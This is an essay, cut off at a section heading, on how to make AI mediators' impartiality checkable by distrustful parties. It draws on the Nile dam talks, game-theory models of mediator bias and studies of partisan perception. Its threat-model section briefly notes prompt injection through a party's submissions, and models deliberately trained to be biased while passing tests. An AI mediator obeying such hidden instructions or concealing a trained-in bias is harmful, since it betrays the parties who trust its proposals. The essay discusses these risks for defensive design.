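# Designing AI mediators whose impartiality disputing parties can verify for themselves

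## What an AI mediator is and why its impartiality needs proof

An AI mediator is a computer system that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help parties in a dispute reach a voluntary agreement. It takes each party's account, often in private, and proposes terms or wording that they might all accept. One research example is the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that people with opposing views can endorse. Parties who distrust each other also have reason to distrust such a system, because whoever builds it, runs it or supplies its documents could bias it toward one of them. Its impartiality is verifiable if each party can check for evidence of it without relying on the word of the other party or the vendor.

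The dispute between Egypt and Ethiopia over the Nile illustrates the difficulty. Ethiopia has built the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, the branch that carries around 85% of the water reaching Egypt, according to African Business' *Trump wades back into Egypt-Ethiopia dam dispute* (2026). allAfrica's *U.S. Signals Readiness to Resume GERD Mediation As Nile Dispute Persists* (2026) reports that Egypt wants a legally binding agreement on how the dam is operated, especially during long droughts, while Ethiopia rejects what it regards as limits on its sovereign right to develop the river. In 2019 President Donald Trump agreed to step in at the request of Egypt's president, and the US Treasury hosted several rounds of talks. At the end of February 2020 the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, met Egyptian and Sudanese ministers separately, without Ethiopia. The U.S. Treasury's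 *Statement by the Secretary of the Treasury* (2020) described the resulting text as "balanced and equitable". Ethiopia replied that the text was "not the outcome of the negotiation", according to VOA's *No Deal From US-Brokered Nile Dam Talks*. Ethiopia and the United States also disagreed about the American role. Ethiopia described the United States as a neutral observer, and Mnuchin answered that this status covered only the regional technical talks.

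Later attempts have fared no better. In January 2026, Trump offered to restart mediation in a letter to Egypt's president that, in the view of African Business, appeared to back Egypt's position. In June he announced that he was "helping the Egyptian President" (*Trump Raises Nile Dam Dispute in Egypt Talks*, 2026), and by October he was calling the dam a "stupid thing" (Egypt Independent, *Trump criticizes Grand Ethiopian Renaissance dam*, 2026). In November, Egypt's foreign minister disclosed that Ethiopia had turned down Somalia's mediation proposal (allAfrica, *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia*, 2026).

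Egypt and Ethiopia would each be unlikely to accept an AI mediator supplied by the other, and the events of 2020 would raise doubts about an American one.

### Mediation, arbitration and the caucus

An arbitrator hears the parties and issues a decision that binds them, which a mediator has no power to do. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), the standard American code of ethics from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, describes a mediator as an impartial third party who helps the parties communicate and "promotes voluntary decision making". The difference matters to governments. Ethiopia, for example, has negotiated over its dam for years while rejecting binding arbitration. It also matters for software, since a system that drafts binding awards is an AI arbitrator, and a party that suspects it of bias cannot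 simply walk away from the result.

In practice, mediation with AI can come close to arbitration. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School's *AI Mediation* recounts a lease dispute in which a landlord wanted $550,000 from a guarantor who refused to pay more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept the answer to himself and asked both sides to accept it unseen if they stayed deadlocked. Both agreed, so ChatGPT would in effect have arbitrated the amount if the deadlock had lasted. They went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000, and learned only afterward that ChatGPT had recommended $275,000.

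Many mediators work by caucus, hearing each party privately before they propose anything. In a caucus, people disclose things they would never admit across the table, such as the lowest offer they would accept. The Model Standards forbid mediators from passing on anything from a private session, directly or indirectly, without the consent of the person who disclosed it. The practice assumes that the caucus room "remains a vault", as Kim puts it in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*. Software can hold many caucuses at the same time. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents a system that talks privately with all the negotiators at once to prepare them for a joint meeting, and compares it with a human mediator in a conflict between roommates.

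The privacy that makes a caucus useful also makes favouritism hard to detect. Suppose a seller tells the mediator in confidence that she would accept as little as $80, and a buyer that he would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal and divides a $20 gain between them. A mediator who knows both limits can propose $82, which gives the buyer $18 of the gain, or $98, which gives the seller $18. Both would accept either price. Because each knows only one limit, neither could tell that the mediator had favoured one of them, so a signed agreement is weak evidence that the mediator was impartial.

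### How parties vet a human mediator

The Model Standards define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice" and also require the mediator to "avoid conduct that gives the appearance of partiality". They have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them, and their sponsors are currently reassessing them, as Susan Nauss Exon and Tom Watts explain in the American Arbitration Association's *Mediation Standards of Conduct*. Still, they describe fairly well how parties come to accept a stranger as their mediator, and each step of that process is harder when the stranger is an AI model.

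Mediators must first make a reasonable inquiry into their own ties to the participants and the subject of the dispute, and disclose any that could raise a question about their impartiality. Even for human mediators, the scope of this duty is uncertain. The State Bar of Michigan records a proposal to clarify which relationships mediators should disclose, prompted by a court decision and a disciplinary ruling that had criticized the lack of clarity. A model has no former clients or relatives, but its vendor, the company that trains and supplies it, has many customers, as well as investors and regulators, and any of them may have a stake in the dispute. Exon and Watts observe that no human mediator is a blank slate, but parties can at least ask a person about upbringing and career. The equivalent facts about a model are the texts it was trained on and the answers its trainers rewarded. The vendor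 may keep these secret, and may not fully know how they affected the model. Asking the model does not help much, because the training that the party suspects also shaped its answer.

After disclosure, the mediation goes ahead if all parties consent. Under the Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, mediators should likewise disclose the technology they use, obtain everyone's informed consent and let parties opt out. But consent is only as informed as the disclosure before it, and consent to a model by name is out of date once the vendor changes what runs under that name.

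Mediators who cannot be impartial must withdraw. If a conflict of interest might undermine the integrity of the mediation, they must withdraw even if the parties want them to stay. This rule depends on people noticing their own bias and acting on it. A vendor can train a model to decline some cases, but the model won't decline a case because of a bias that nobody has noticed, and anyone who biased it on purpose would be unlikely to also train it to decline the affected cases.

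The remaining safeguard is reputation, which the code does not regulate but which probably does much to keep human mediators impartial. A mediator who favours one side risks losing referrals from every lawyer who hears of it. A good record is weaker evidence of impartiality for a model, because someone could train it to be biased only when a particular government is a party. A thousand fairly handled lease disputes would then reveal nothing about how it would handle that government's dispute over a river. The record may also come from an earlier version of the model.

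### Where a language model can pick up a tilt

An AI mediator's output depends on text that people wrote and choices that people made. For that reason, CMI's *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*, the guidelines of a peace mediation organisation, warns against treating any AI output as neutral. Some practitioners still expect software to be more impartial than people. Miles Mediation & Arbitration, a dispute resolution firm that the Program on Negotiation quotes, reasons that emotions and personal biases do not influence AI systems. A model does not get tired of a rude party or seek repeat business, but people's choices affect its output at six layers.

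A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to calculate how probable each possible next word is in a text. The weights get most of their content from pretraining, in which the vendor starts with random weights, runs the model over an enormous collection of text and keeps adjusting the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. (Formally, the vendor minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word.) The model therefore picks up patterns in the collection. If most of the writing about the Nile calls Egypt's share of the water a historic right, and little of it calls the dam Ethiopia's right to develop, the model will produce the first phrase more readily, even if nobody intended that. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a study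 of language models as mediators, warns that inherited bias would prevent a model from being a neutral facilitator, and that a western slant could worsen outcomes in disputes between cultures. The study's participants were American, so the size of the second effect is still unknown.

A pretrained model only continues text. Fine-tuning trains it to answer questions and follow instructions. The vendor first trains it on examples of good answers. People or other models then score its answers using a guide, and whoever writes that guide decides what a balanced answer looks like. The vendor adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

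The operator, the organisation that runs the mediation service, then writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation. These don't change the model's weights, but they can affect every proposal it makes. An instruction to treat present water use as the baseline would favour Egypt, though it might look like a technicality. The model also works from documents, such as treaties, river-flow data and the parties' submissions. If nobody supplies a certain drought study, the model may never take it into account. A party can also hide instructions in a submission for the model to follow, which security researchers call prompt injection.

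The serving software sits between the model's weights and the parties. It loads the weights, combines the instructions, documents and conversation into one text, picks each word from the calculated probabilities, and filters the result. It can also send the two parties' sessions to different models. An update can replace the weights or any part of this software overnight, so evidence that a party gathered about the old version may not hold for the new one.

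| Layer | Who controls it | What a party can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The vendor, and indirectly everyone whose writing it collects | Little beyond a general description |
| Fine-tuning | The vendor, or another firm that adapts the model | Published principles, seldom the examples or scores |
| Operator's instructions | The operator | Nothing, unless the operator publishes them |
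| Documents supplied | Each party for its own submissions, the operator for the rest | Its own submissions; in a caucus, not the other party's |
| Serving software | The vendor or the company that hosts the machines | Only the replies |
| Updates | The vendor and the operator | At most a version name |

### Being impartial, seeming impartial and being shown to be impartial

A mediator's impartiality depends on its conduct and proposals, but whether it seems impartial depends on what others believe. An impartial mediator can therefore seem biased, and a biased one can seem impartial. In 2023 Kenya declared itself neutral in Sudan's civil war after Sudan had protested against Kenyan leadership of regional peace talks, as NTV Uganda reported. Kenya may well have been neutral, but it did not seem so to Sudan, whose view mattered. Conversely, the mediator who proposes $98 is biased, but its warm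 and even-handed language makes it seem impartial.

A mediator's impartiality is hard to prove because the evidence has to persuade someone who assumes the worst and discounts anything the mediator could have faked. A denial isn't enough, because it gives neither side anything to check. When Sudan's army chief called one mediation biased because the United Arab Emirates took part, he had in mind the widespread accusation that the Emirates support his enemies. The Emirates deny supplying them with weapons, fighters or fuel, according to DW. The U.S. Treasury went a little further in 2020, when it said its Nile text was based on provisions proposed by teams from Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan. Ethiopia could have checked that claim line by line if all three delegations had been given a record tracing each clause to the submission behind it.

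A single outcome rarely shows whether a mediator is impartial. ChatGPT's figure of $275,000 in the lease dispute was $60,000 below the midpoint between the two sides' positions. From that figure alone, no one can tell whether the landlord's claim was weak, ChatGPT favored tenants, or the result was due to chance.

Parties accept human mediators on less evidence than this, and a human usually stays in charge anyway, so it is fair to question the need for proof. Most current tools assist a trained mediator, and in *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds draw on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts to argue that they should continue to do so. Human control reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a mediator who relies on a model's summary of two long caucuses adopts any slant in the summary, often without time to reread the originals.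 A model's bias can also reach beyond one mediator's cases, pushing every dispute in which the model is used in the same direction.

### Who might tilt the mediator

Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of who might interfere with a system and what they can reach. For an AI mediator, it covers deliberate interference by the other party, the vendor or the host government, as well as unintended bias. Incompetence is a separate problem, because advice that serves both sides equally badly is impartial, though of little use. When the Institute for Integrated Transitions tested six leading models on three real conflict scenarios, none reached the pass mark of 50 points (*AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing*, 2026).

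The other party controls its own submissions and can test them on the same model until it finds phrasing that shifts the proposals in its favor. Kirill Dmitriev, Russia's envoy in the talks on Ukraine, described in November 2026 how one can ask an AI system to make a draft peace agreement reflect the Russian position more fully, according to 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026). That is ordinary advocacy, but at the same conference he also suggested that Russian models could help draft diplomatic agreements, according to Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026). A Ukrainian negotiator would have to wonder whether someone had built such a model to favor Russia.

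The vendor has access to the weights and updates, and usually to the serving software. It might tamper with the mediator to please a large customer or a government, or a single employee might do so without the company's knowledge. The host government is the state with jurisdiction over the vendor or over the data centre where the model runs. It may be able to compel a change and forbid anyone to mention it, and it may itself be a party to the dispute or an ally of one. These suspects can also work together, so even a party that believes the vendor has no motive of its own still has to consider what a government could make the vendor do.

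Accidental bias is the easiest kind to look for because nobody is trying to hide it, so ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding it. Someone who biases a mediator deliberately may know the tests and have trained the model to pass them. Results good enough to rule out accidental bias may therefore not reassure a party that suspects deliberate bias.

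## Why opposed parties believe or reject a mediator

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade its generals to withdraw. His envoy told General Galtieri that the British would fight if there was no settlement. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but they did. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

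The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), traces the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain, as he later wrote, so he had reason to give his warning even if he thought it false. Russia was on Serbia's side and had no reason to frighten it needlessly. Kydd mentions a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little, so the case illustrates his argument rather than proving it. More surprisingly, he claims that a mediator who favoured neither side would have had the same trouble being believed as Haig.

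### The trouble with a mediator who only wants peace

Kydd's model has two sides that must divide something worth 1 in total, such as a territory. The listener, the side the mediator talks to, prefers the present division to a fight. Its opponent may or may not, depending on how much a fight would cost it, and the listener does not know that cost. Events then run in four steps:

1. Chance sets the opponent's cost of fighting, with every value between zero and an upper limit equally likely. An opponent with a low cost is resolute: it would rather fight than live with the present division. One with a high cost is weak.
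2. The mediator receives a signal about which kind of opponent this is. The signal is right more often than not, and the listener does not see it.
3. The mediator tells the listener that the opponent is weak or resolute. She can lie, and talking costs her nothing.
4. The listener proposes a division, and the opponent accepts it or fights.

If the two sides agree and the listener keeps a share *x*, the mediator's payoff is *bx*. If they fight, it is *bp* − *c*, where *p* is the listener's chance of winning and *c* is the mediator's loss from the fight itself. The mediator's bias is *b*. When *b* is zero, she is unbiased in Kydd's sense, meaning she does not care who gets what and only wants to avoid a fight. She leans toward the listener if *b* is positive and toward the opponent if it is negative.

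In Kydd's illustration, the listener holds 0.6 of the territory and has a 40% chance of winning a fight. The opponent's cost lies between 0 and 0.4, which makes it as likely to be weak as resolute. The signal is right 60% of the time, and a fight costs the listener and the mediator 0.3 each. If the listener believes whatever the mediator tells it, Kydd's formulas give these results:

| The mediator calls the opponent | Share the listener proposes to keep | Chance of a fight if her signal was "weak" | Chance of a fight if her signal was "resolute" |
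|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 20% | 30% |
| Resolute | 0.42 | 3% | 5% |

A mediator who cares only about avoiding a fight would always tell a party that its opponent is resolute, whatever signal she received, because the party would then concede more and a fight would be less likely. The party can work this out, so it learns nothing from her and ignores her even when she is right.

A mediator on the listener's side, by contrast, dislikes unnecessary concessions. If her signal was "weak", telling the truth lets the listener ask for 0.50 instead of 0.42, and she weighs that against the greater risk of a fight. At these values, slight sympathy is not enough to make her tell the truth. She does so only if *b* is above about 0.78, where 1 means she values the listener's share as much as the listener does. Above about 1.38, she would call a resolute opponent weak to prevent a concession that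 the listener itself would want to make. Kydd calls such a mediator "more royalist than the king". Between these two limits, the listener can believe her warning that the opponent is resolute, because she would gladly have reported weakness if her signal had been "weak".

The opponent may also welcome a mediator who is biased against it. In an earlier draft of the paper, Kydd (2002) argues that NATO sought a mediator who favored Serbia because only such a person could convince Milosevic that NATO would invade. But suitable people are rare. Haig was well placed to judge whether the British would fight because he had worked with British officials for years, but that work had probably also made him partial to them.

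The model covers one tactic, obtaining a concession by warning a party about the other side's resolve. Mediators also draft proposals, set agendas and, if they represent powerful states, offer rewards and make threats. Kydd also assumes that the mediator has her own information, from research or intelligence, since parties who would bluff to each other would also bluff to her. He concludes that mediation reduces the likelihood of conflict, but with the values above, an honest mediator whom the listener believes leaves the overall chance of a fight at 12.5%, the same as without her. The listener still benefits, by conceding more to resolute opponents and less to weak ones.

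The same problem can arise in an ordinary sale. Suppose the seller would accept $80 and the buyer would pay $100. A mediator who wants only a signed agreement could tell the buyer that the seller will refuse anything under $95, so a buyer who knows what the mediator wants should discount the warning. An AI mediator would deserve similar doubt if its vendor had trained it to reach as many agreements as possible, or advertised its settlement rate. Kydd wrote about diplomats, so this is an inference from his model, but it means that a vendor that favors neither party can still give both a reason to disbelieve its product.

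### When parties can believe an unbiased mediator

In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a different task, mediating between parties who doubt each other's good faith more than each other's strength. Each party can cooperate or cheat. If the other party cooperates, a trustworthy party prefers to cooperate too, while an untrustworthy one prefers to cheat. The mediator knows something about each party's past behavior and can vouch for that party or warn the other against it.

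A mediator who wants only cooperation would vouch for everybody. A mediator biased toward one party would vouch for that party even if it intended to cheat, because she would rather see it exploit the other side than have no deal. If the parties meet only once, they can believe only a mediator who prefers no deal to a deal in which either side exploits the other. She might favour a moderate settlement that gives something to both. In the published version, Kydd (2006) adds that parties can also believe a mediator who has a limited bias, or who doesn't care about the issue, if she wants to keep a reputation for honesty.

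Theorists disagree partly because they mean different things by "unbiased". In Kydd's 2003 model, an unbiased mediator is indifferent to how the parties divide the territory. Rauchhaus found in a similar model that neutral mediators can be credible about resolve, but meant mediators whose preferred outcome lies between the two possible settlements. Kydd points out that the two results do not necessarily conflict. Kydd, Rauchhaus, and Smith and Stam all find that a mediator who wants only peace is ineffective. This shared finding matters more for the design of an AI mediator than the disagreement over bias.

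An unbiased mediator can also become credible if she has something to lose by lying. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues studied contentious issues between states from 1816 to 2001 and found that third parties managed conflicts more often, and more successfully, when the potential mediator was a democracy, when the world was more democratic, and when the disputants belonged to more of the same international organisations. The researchers think a mediator has more to lose by deceiving the parties in these conditions.

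Some parties will accept a biased mediator. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper on how parties choose mediators, finds that parties who know little about each other accept one as long as the bias is not too strong, and that such a mediator promotes peace as effectively as an unbiased one.

### The record in civil and interstate wars

Mediators of any kind seem to help. Kydd cites a study of civil wars in which Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than on their own. Kydd predicts that biased mediators succeed by getting concessions from the side they favour, and he cites Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988 as a test. Gelpi found that the state challenging the status quo did worse when it was allied to the mediator. But many of those mediators were great powers, and Kydd concedes that they may have influenced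 their allies with rewards and threats instead of information.

The best-known evidence on civil wars comes from Isak Svensson's *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013), which reports that mediators biased toward the government were particularly effective at producing settlements in internal conflicts between 1989 and 2003. Unlike Kydd, Svensson explains this by the government's fear that rebels will misuse the recognition and power a peace deal gives them. Rebels can ease that fear, he argues, by accepting a mediator from the government's camp. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) summarizes Svensson's work as finding that mediators biased toward the rebels had no effect on whether the parties signed.

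Bias also seems to affect what the parties sign. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) argues that neutral mediators have an incentive to rush an agreement at the expense of its quality because they mostly want to end the war, while biased mediators take more care to protect their own side. Across the peace agreements reached since 1989, biased mediators did better than neutral ones at securing power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and security guarantees from outsiders. But those biased toward governments also tended to bring amnesties for the government side.

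One remedy is to use a team that includes a mediator biased toward each party. Almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved several mediators, and Menninga found that teams balanced in this way were more likely to produce an agreement. The effect held only for small teams, and the results on whether the agreements then stopped the violence were less straightforward.

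In *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, Beber (2012) argues instead that biased mediators are relatively ineffective and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. His evidence for the first claim is qualitative, so it shows that the claim is plausible but doesn't measure how much bias matters.

All of the statistical comparisons share a weakness because nobody assigns mediators to wars at random. Mediation goes to the hardest cases, those the parties could not settle alone, and according to Svensson, parties in civil conflicts accept it only in the costliest ones. If well-connected friends of a government also pick the wars they expect to settle and leave the rest to neutral organisations, biased mediators will look better than they are. Parties do not choose arbitrators at random either, so Sergio Puig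 and Anton Strezhnev studied them with an experiment on 266 participants, as Disputing's *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2016) describes. AI mediators make experiments much easier, since a researcher can give one dispute to several mediators, or to the same one many times.

The record suggests that bias need not disqualify a mediator. But biased mediators were useful in large part because they were states, which could, for example, influence an ally or guarantee its security. An AI mediator can do neither, so it depends more on whether the parties believe what it tells them.

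### A reporting rule fixed in advance

In Kydd's 2003 model, the listener disbelieves the unbiased mediator because the mediator decides what to say after learning the facts, and the truth is sometimes bad for peace. A mediator with no stake in the territory still has a motive to lie when a lie would protect peace. Parties therefore need a mediator that is honest and has no stake. If the mediator is software, its honesty might come from a rule that specifies what it reports or proposes for each thing it might learn. The designers would fix the rule before the dispute began, and both parties could inspect it.

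That is an inference from the model, and Kydd dismisses something close to it for human mediators. In mechanism design, the economic theory of such rules, the mediator is "really an automaton", he writes. To keep the parties honest, it must sometimes allow a conflict that it has learned enough to prevent. Kydd objects that a mediator who wants peace would not go through with this, but a program could.

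Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, modeled a dispute in which each side is strong or weak and knows only its own strength. The mediator hears each side in confidence, then proposes a split or gives up, and she cannot enforce anything. They proved that if she can commit to the best rule, she prevents exactly as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, give a version with concrete numbers. Two players share 100 points. If they fight, only 70 remain, which two equally strong players divide evenly and a strong player takes entirely from a weak one. When each player is as likely to be strong as weak, the best rule is as follows:

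| What the players tell the mediator | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 for the strong player with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise gives up, and they fight |

If both players are honest and accept every proposal, they avoid a fight seven times out of eight. The rule works by leaving a strong player unsure whether its opponent is weak. When the mediator offers a strong player 50 points, the chance that its opponent is weak is 3/7. Fighting would bring 70 points with probability 3/7 and 35 with probability 4/7, an average of 50, so the strong player has no reason to refuse. If it knew its opponent was weak, it would fight for the 70 points instead of accepting 50.

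The mediator's willingness to give up keeps weak players from claiming to be strong, but it is hard for a human to sustain. Two strong players would both accept a 50–50 split, so a mediator who wants peace will be tempted to offer it every time, and once players expect that, weak ones lose their reason to be honest. Hörner and colleagues accept that if a mediator cannot commit to giving up, mediation may do no better than direct talks. Casella and colleagues note that mediation's advantage over direct talks also disappears in a very similar model where each side's secret is its own cost of fighting rather than its strength.

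An experiment tested the rule on 144 people, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In one part, paired players sent messages directly to each other. In another, they wrote in confidence to a computer that followed the rule. The rule stayed on a screen in the room throughout. Weak players admitted their weakness 31% of the time to each other and 57% of the time to the computer. When only a third of the players were strong, they admitted it 30% of the time to each other and 64% of the time to the computer. When a third participant mediated without any announced rule, the rates in these two settings were 38% and 49%. People were therefore more candid with a mediator whose rule they knew.

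Yet the computer brought no more peace than direct talks. The rule leaves a strong player indifferent between accepting an offer of 50 and refusing it, so if even a few weak players have claimed to be strong, refusing becomes the better choice. Players lied and refused often enough to cancel the gain. A rule for real disputes would have to work despite such behaviour, probably by proposing terms that leave each party clearly better off than fighting, though this would lower the theoretical success rate.

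The students also had no reason to suspect that the computer secretly followed a different rule, but Egypt and Ethiopia would. A language model would be harder to check, because its weights do not contain a short table that a delegation could read. One possible solution, again an inference, is to let an ordinary program decide what passes from one caucus to the other and use the language model only to interview the parties and word the proposals. The parties could then inspect the program line by line, though they would still need evidence that it was the one running and that the model's wording did not reveal what the program withheld.

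### Offers from an adversary

In experiments, people think less of a proposal when they believe it comes from their adversary, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. Game theorists assume instead that parties judge an offer only by what is in it.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues ran three studies of reactive devaluation (*Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, 2002). In one, Israeli Jews evaluated a real peace plan written by Israelis. Those told it came from the Palestinians judged it less favourably than those told it came from the Israeli government. In another, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each thought less of a Palestinian plan when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

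Reactions to a proposal depended on more than its author's nationality. Maoz and colleagues also attributed a proposal to the Israeli government of the day, which was dovish. Arabs and hawkish Jews both considered it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while dovish Jews did not. Hawks, it seems, distrusted a government of their own nation much as they would an opponent. The third study examined whether people interpreted the terms differently depending on the supposed author. For instance, people might read a clause about security arrangements as protection or as occupation, depending on who they think proposed it.

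Discounting an adversary's proposal is partly sensible, because when a text is long and its effects are uncertain, its authorship is a clue about whom it favours. In the first study, however, readers were misinformed about the author and marked down a plan that their own side had written.

A mediator can help by presenting proposals as its own rather than as the adversary's. This works only while the parties regard the mediator as separate from the adversary. If a Ukrainian delegation knew that a Russian company had built the model, it might devalue a proposal it would have accepted from another source. Designers can measure this effect before a negotiation by showing people from each side the same proposal attributed to different sources.

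Reactive devaluation also complicates using a record that traces each clause to its source, because it shows the parties which clauses came from their adversary. The operator could seal the record until both parties have given a first judgement of the text, then open it before they sign.

Parties may also judge a proposal differently once they know the other side's answer. In an experiment described in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had proposed, and their judgment of it depended on whether the report said the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. A mediator can avoid this effect by asking both parties to answer privately and announcing the result only after both have answered.

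### When both sides see bias

Parties also judge the mediator's conduct, and the closest evidence on this comes from television news. In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen killed hundreds of Palestinian and Lebanese civilians in Beirut, or thousands by some counts, and journalists asked whether Israeli forces had allowed it. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), showed the same network news reports about the massacre to people with different views of the conflict. According to PsyBlog's *Media Bias Seems Greater When You Care About The Issue*, the viewers were 144 Stanford undergraduates, some of them from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students both rated the programmes, and the people responsible for them, as biased against their own side, a pattern researchers now call the hostile media effect.

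Vallone and colleagues describe two reasons partisans see coverage as biased against them. Partisans who agree about what a programme contained can disagree about whether it was fair, because each side thinks the facts favour it and expects fair coverage to reflect that. Partisans also differ over what they saw. According to the Washington Post, pro-Israeli viewers counted 16 favourable references to Israel and 57 unfavourable ones. Pro-Arab viewers of the same clips were just as sure that the programmes were biased against them. The best-informed partisans were the most likely to see bias.

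A mediator's summary of a dispute resembles a news report in the relevant ways, so an AI mediator will probably meet the same reaction. A study of American students watching television cannot show how strong that reaction would be. Some complaints will also have a real basis. During the peace process in Sri Lanka, Norway supported the organisation that the Tamil Tigers, the weaker side, needed for the negotiations, and the Sinhalese majority came to see Norway as partial to the rebels. Svensson explains that treating unequal parties identically can undermine the weaker one, but helping it catch up looks like taking its side. So the parties may agree about everything the mediator did and still disagree about what impartiality required.

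For these reasons, the parties' own ratings are poor evidence of impartiality. Suppose that a mediator favours party A by 2 points, and that each party perceives it as 5 points more hostile than it is. A will report a bias of 3 points against itself, and B a bias of 7 points against itself. Both complain even though the mediator favours A, so complaints from both sides do not show that it is impartial. Half the difference between the two reported biases is 2, the true figure, but only because both parties exaggerate equally. If A's delegation were better informed and exaggerated by 9 points, it would also report a bias of 7 points, and the mediator would look balanced. Surveys that ask users how politically slanted a chatbot is need the same caution.

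Ratings are more useful for comparisons. If researchers randomly give each member of a delegation one of two versions of a proposal, both groups should exaggerate by about the same amount on average, so the difference between their ratings shows the effect of the change in wording. Ratings also predict whether the parties will accept a proposal, which matters in any voluntary process. A low score from one party is therefore a good reason to talk to that party and reread the proposal, but an evaluator has to examine the proposals themselves to find out whether the mediator favoured anyone.

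## Agreeing on a definition of impartiality that can be tested

An evaluator needs a definition of favouritism to check a mediator's proposals for it, and reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose an AI mediator in the Nile dispute asks Egypt and Ethiopia the same number of questions in the same polite tone, but always proposes terms that protect whichever country already uses the water. It passes a test of equal procedure, and it also passes a test that swaps the countries' names, because it protects the present user whatever that country is called. But it fails a test of equal gains if most of the benefit goes to Egypt each time.

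The parties should agree on a definition before anyone runs a test. Afterwards, each would know which definition makes the mediator look biased against it, and would have a reason to insist on that one. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a similar idea from the philosopher John Rawls, that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society, so that they cannot tailor the rules to their advantage. Egypt and Ethiopia already know their positions, so choosing early only stops them from tailoring the definition to the test results.

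The main candidates are these:

| Definition | What a tester could measure | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment in procedure | Time, questions and tone in each party's sessions | Terms that favour one party |
| Unchanged results when the parties' names are exchanged | Differences between the two sets of proposals | A rule that favours a role, such as landlord or present user |
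| Equal accuracy in representing each party | Errors and omissions in the mediator's account of each position | Lopsided terms that follow an accurate account |
| Equal weight per person | Whether the winning text is the one that wins when every person counts the same | A large group overriding a small one |
| Equal weight per side | Whether the winning text is the one that wins when every side counts the same | Members of the larger side counting for less |
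| Equal gain over the fallback | How much better each party does than if talks fail | An unfair advantage in the fallback itself |

### Procedure, names and accuracy

Professional codes mostly define impartiality by how mediators behave. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) asks mediators to run a balanced process that treats everyone fairly and to have no material interest in the outcome. It also distinguishes impartiality from neutrality, because a UN mediator must uphold certain universal principles and may need to tell the parties so. By that standard, an AI mediator could refuse to draft a term that breached international law and still be impartial.

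The US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS) forbids its mediators to display favouritism toward any party or its position. Mediators must also withdraw if any party believes that the appearance of impartiality is compromised. The withdrawal rule may work for people because a mediation service can replace them. But almost all software would fail if judged by this rule, because committed partisans tend to see even balanced accounts as hostile.

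Defining impartiality by procedure appeals to mediators because they control the procedure, whereas the parties control the outcome. Equal treatment is also easy to check by counting. But the two sides may not approve equally of a reply that treats them equally. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate AI replies to questions on 20 contested political issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies that gave each side one short paragraph received an average approval of 0.68 from people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 from those on the liberal side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for one written from their side. The researchers attributed this to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

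A party that suspects the vendor of secretly favouring its opponent will care more about a swap test, which runs the same dispute twice with the parties' identities exchanged. This can be done with software but not with a human mediator. The parties first have to agree which facts belong to identity and which to the merits. A tenant's nationality should make no difference to a rent dispute, but her payment record might, and whether her income should matter is open to argument.

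Equal accuracy matters most to a party that expects the mediator to misunderstand it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model which predicts people's preferences should be equally accurate for everyone, and compares unequal accuracy to a confusing ballot that some voters cannot fill in. It warns that language models may predict less well for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. A tester could ask each party to rank several drafts and count how often the mediator had predicted the order correctly. The parties would also need to set a minimum score, because a mediator that predicted both parties' rankings equally badly would otherwise pass.

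### Counting people and counting sides

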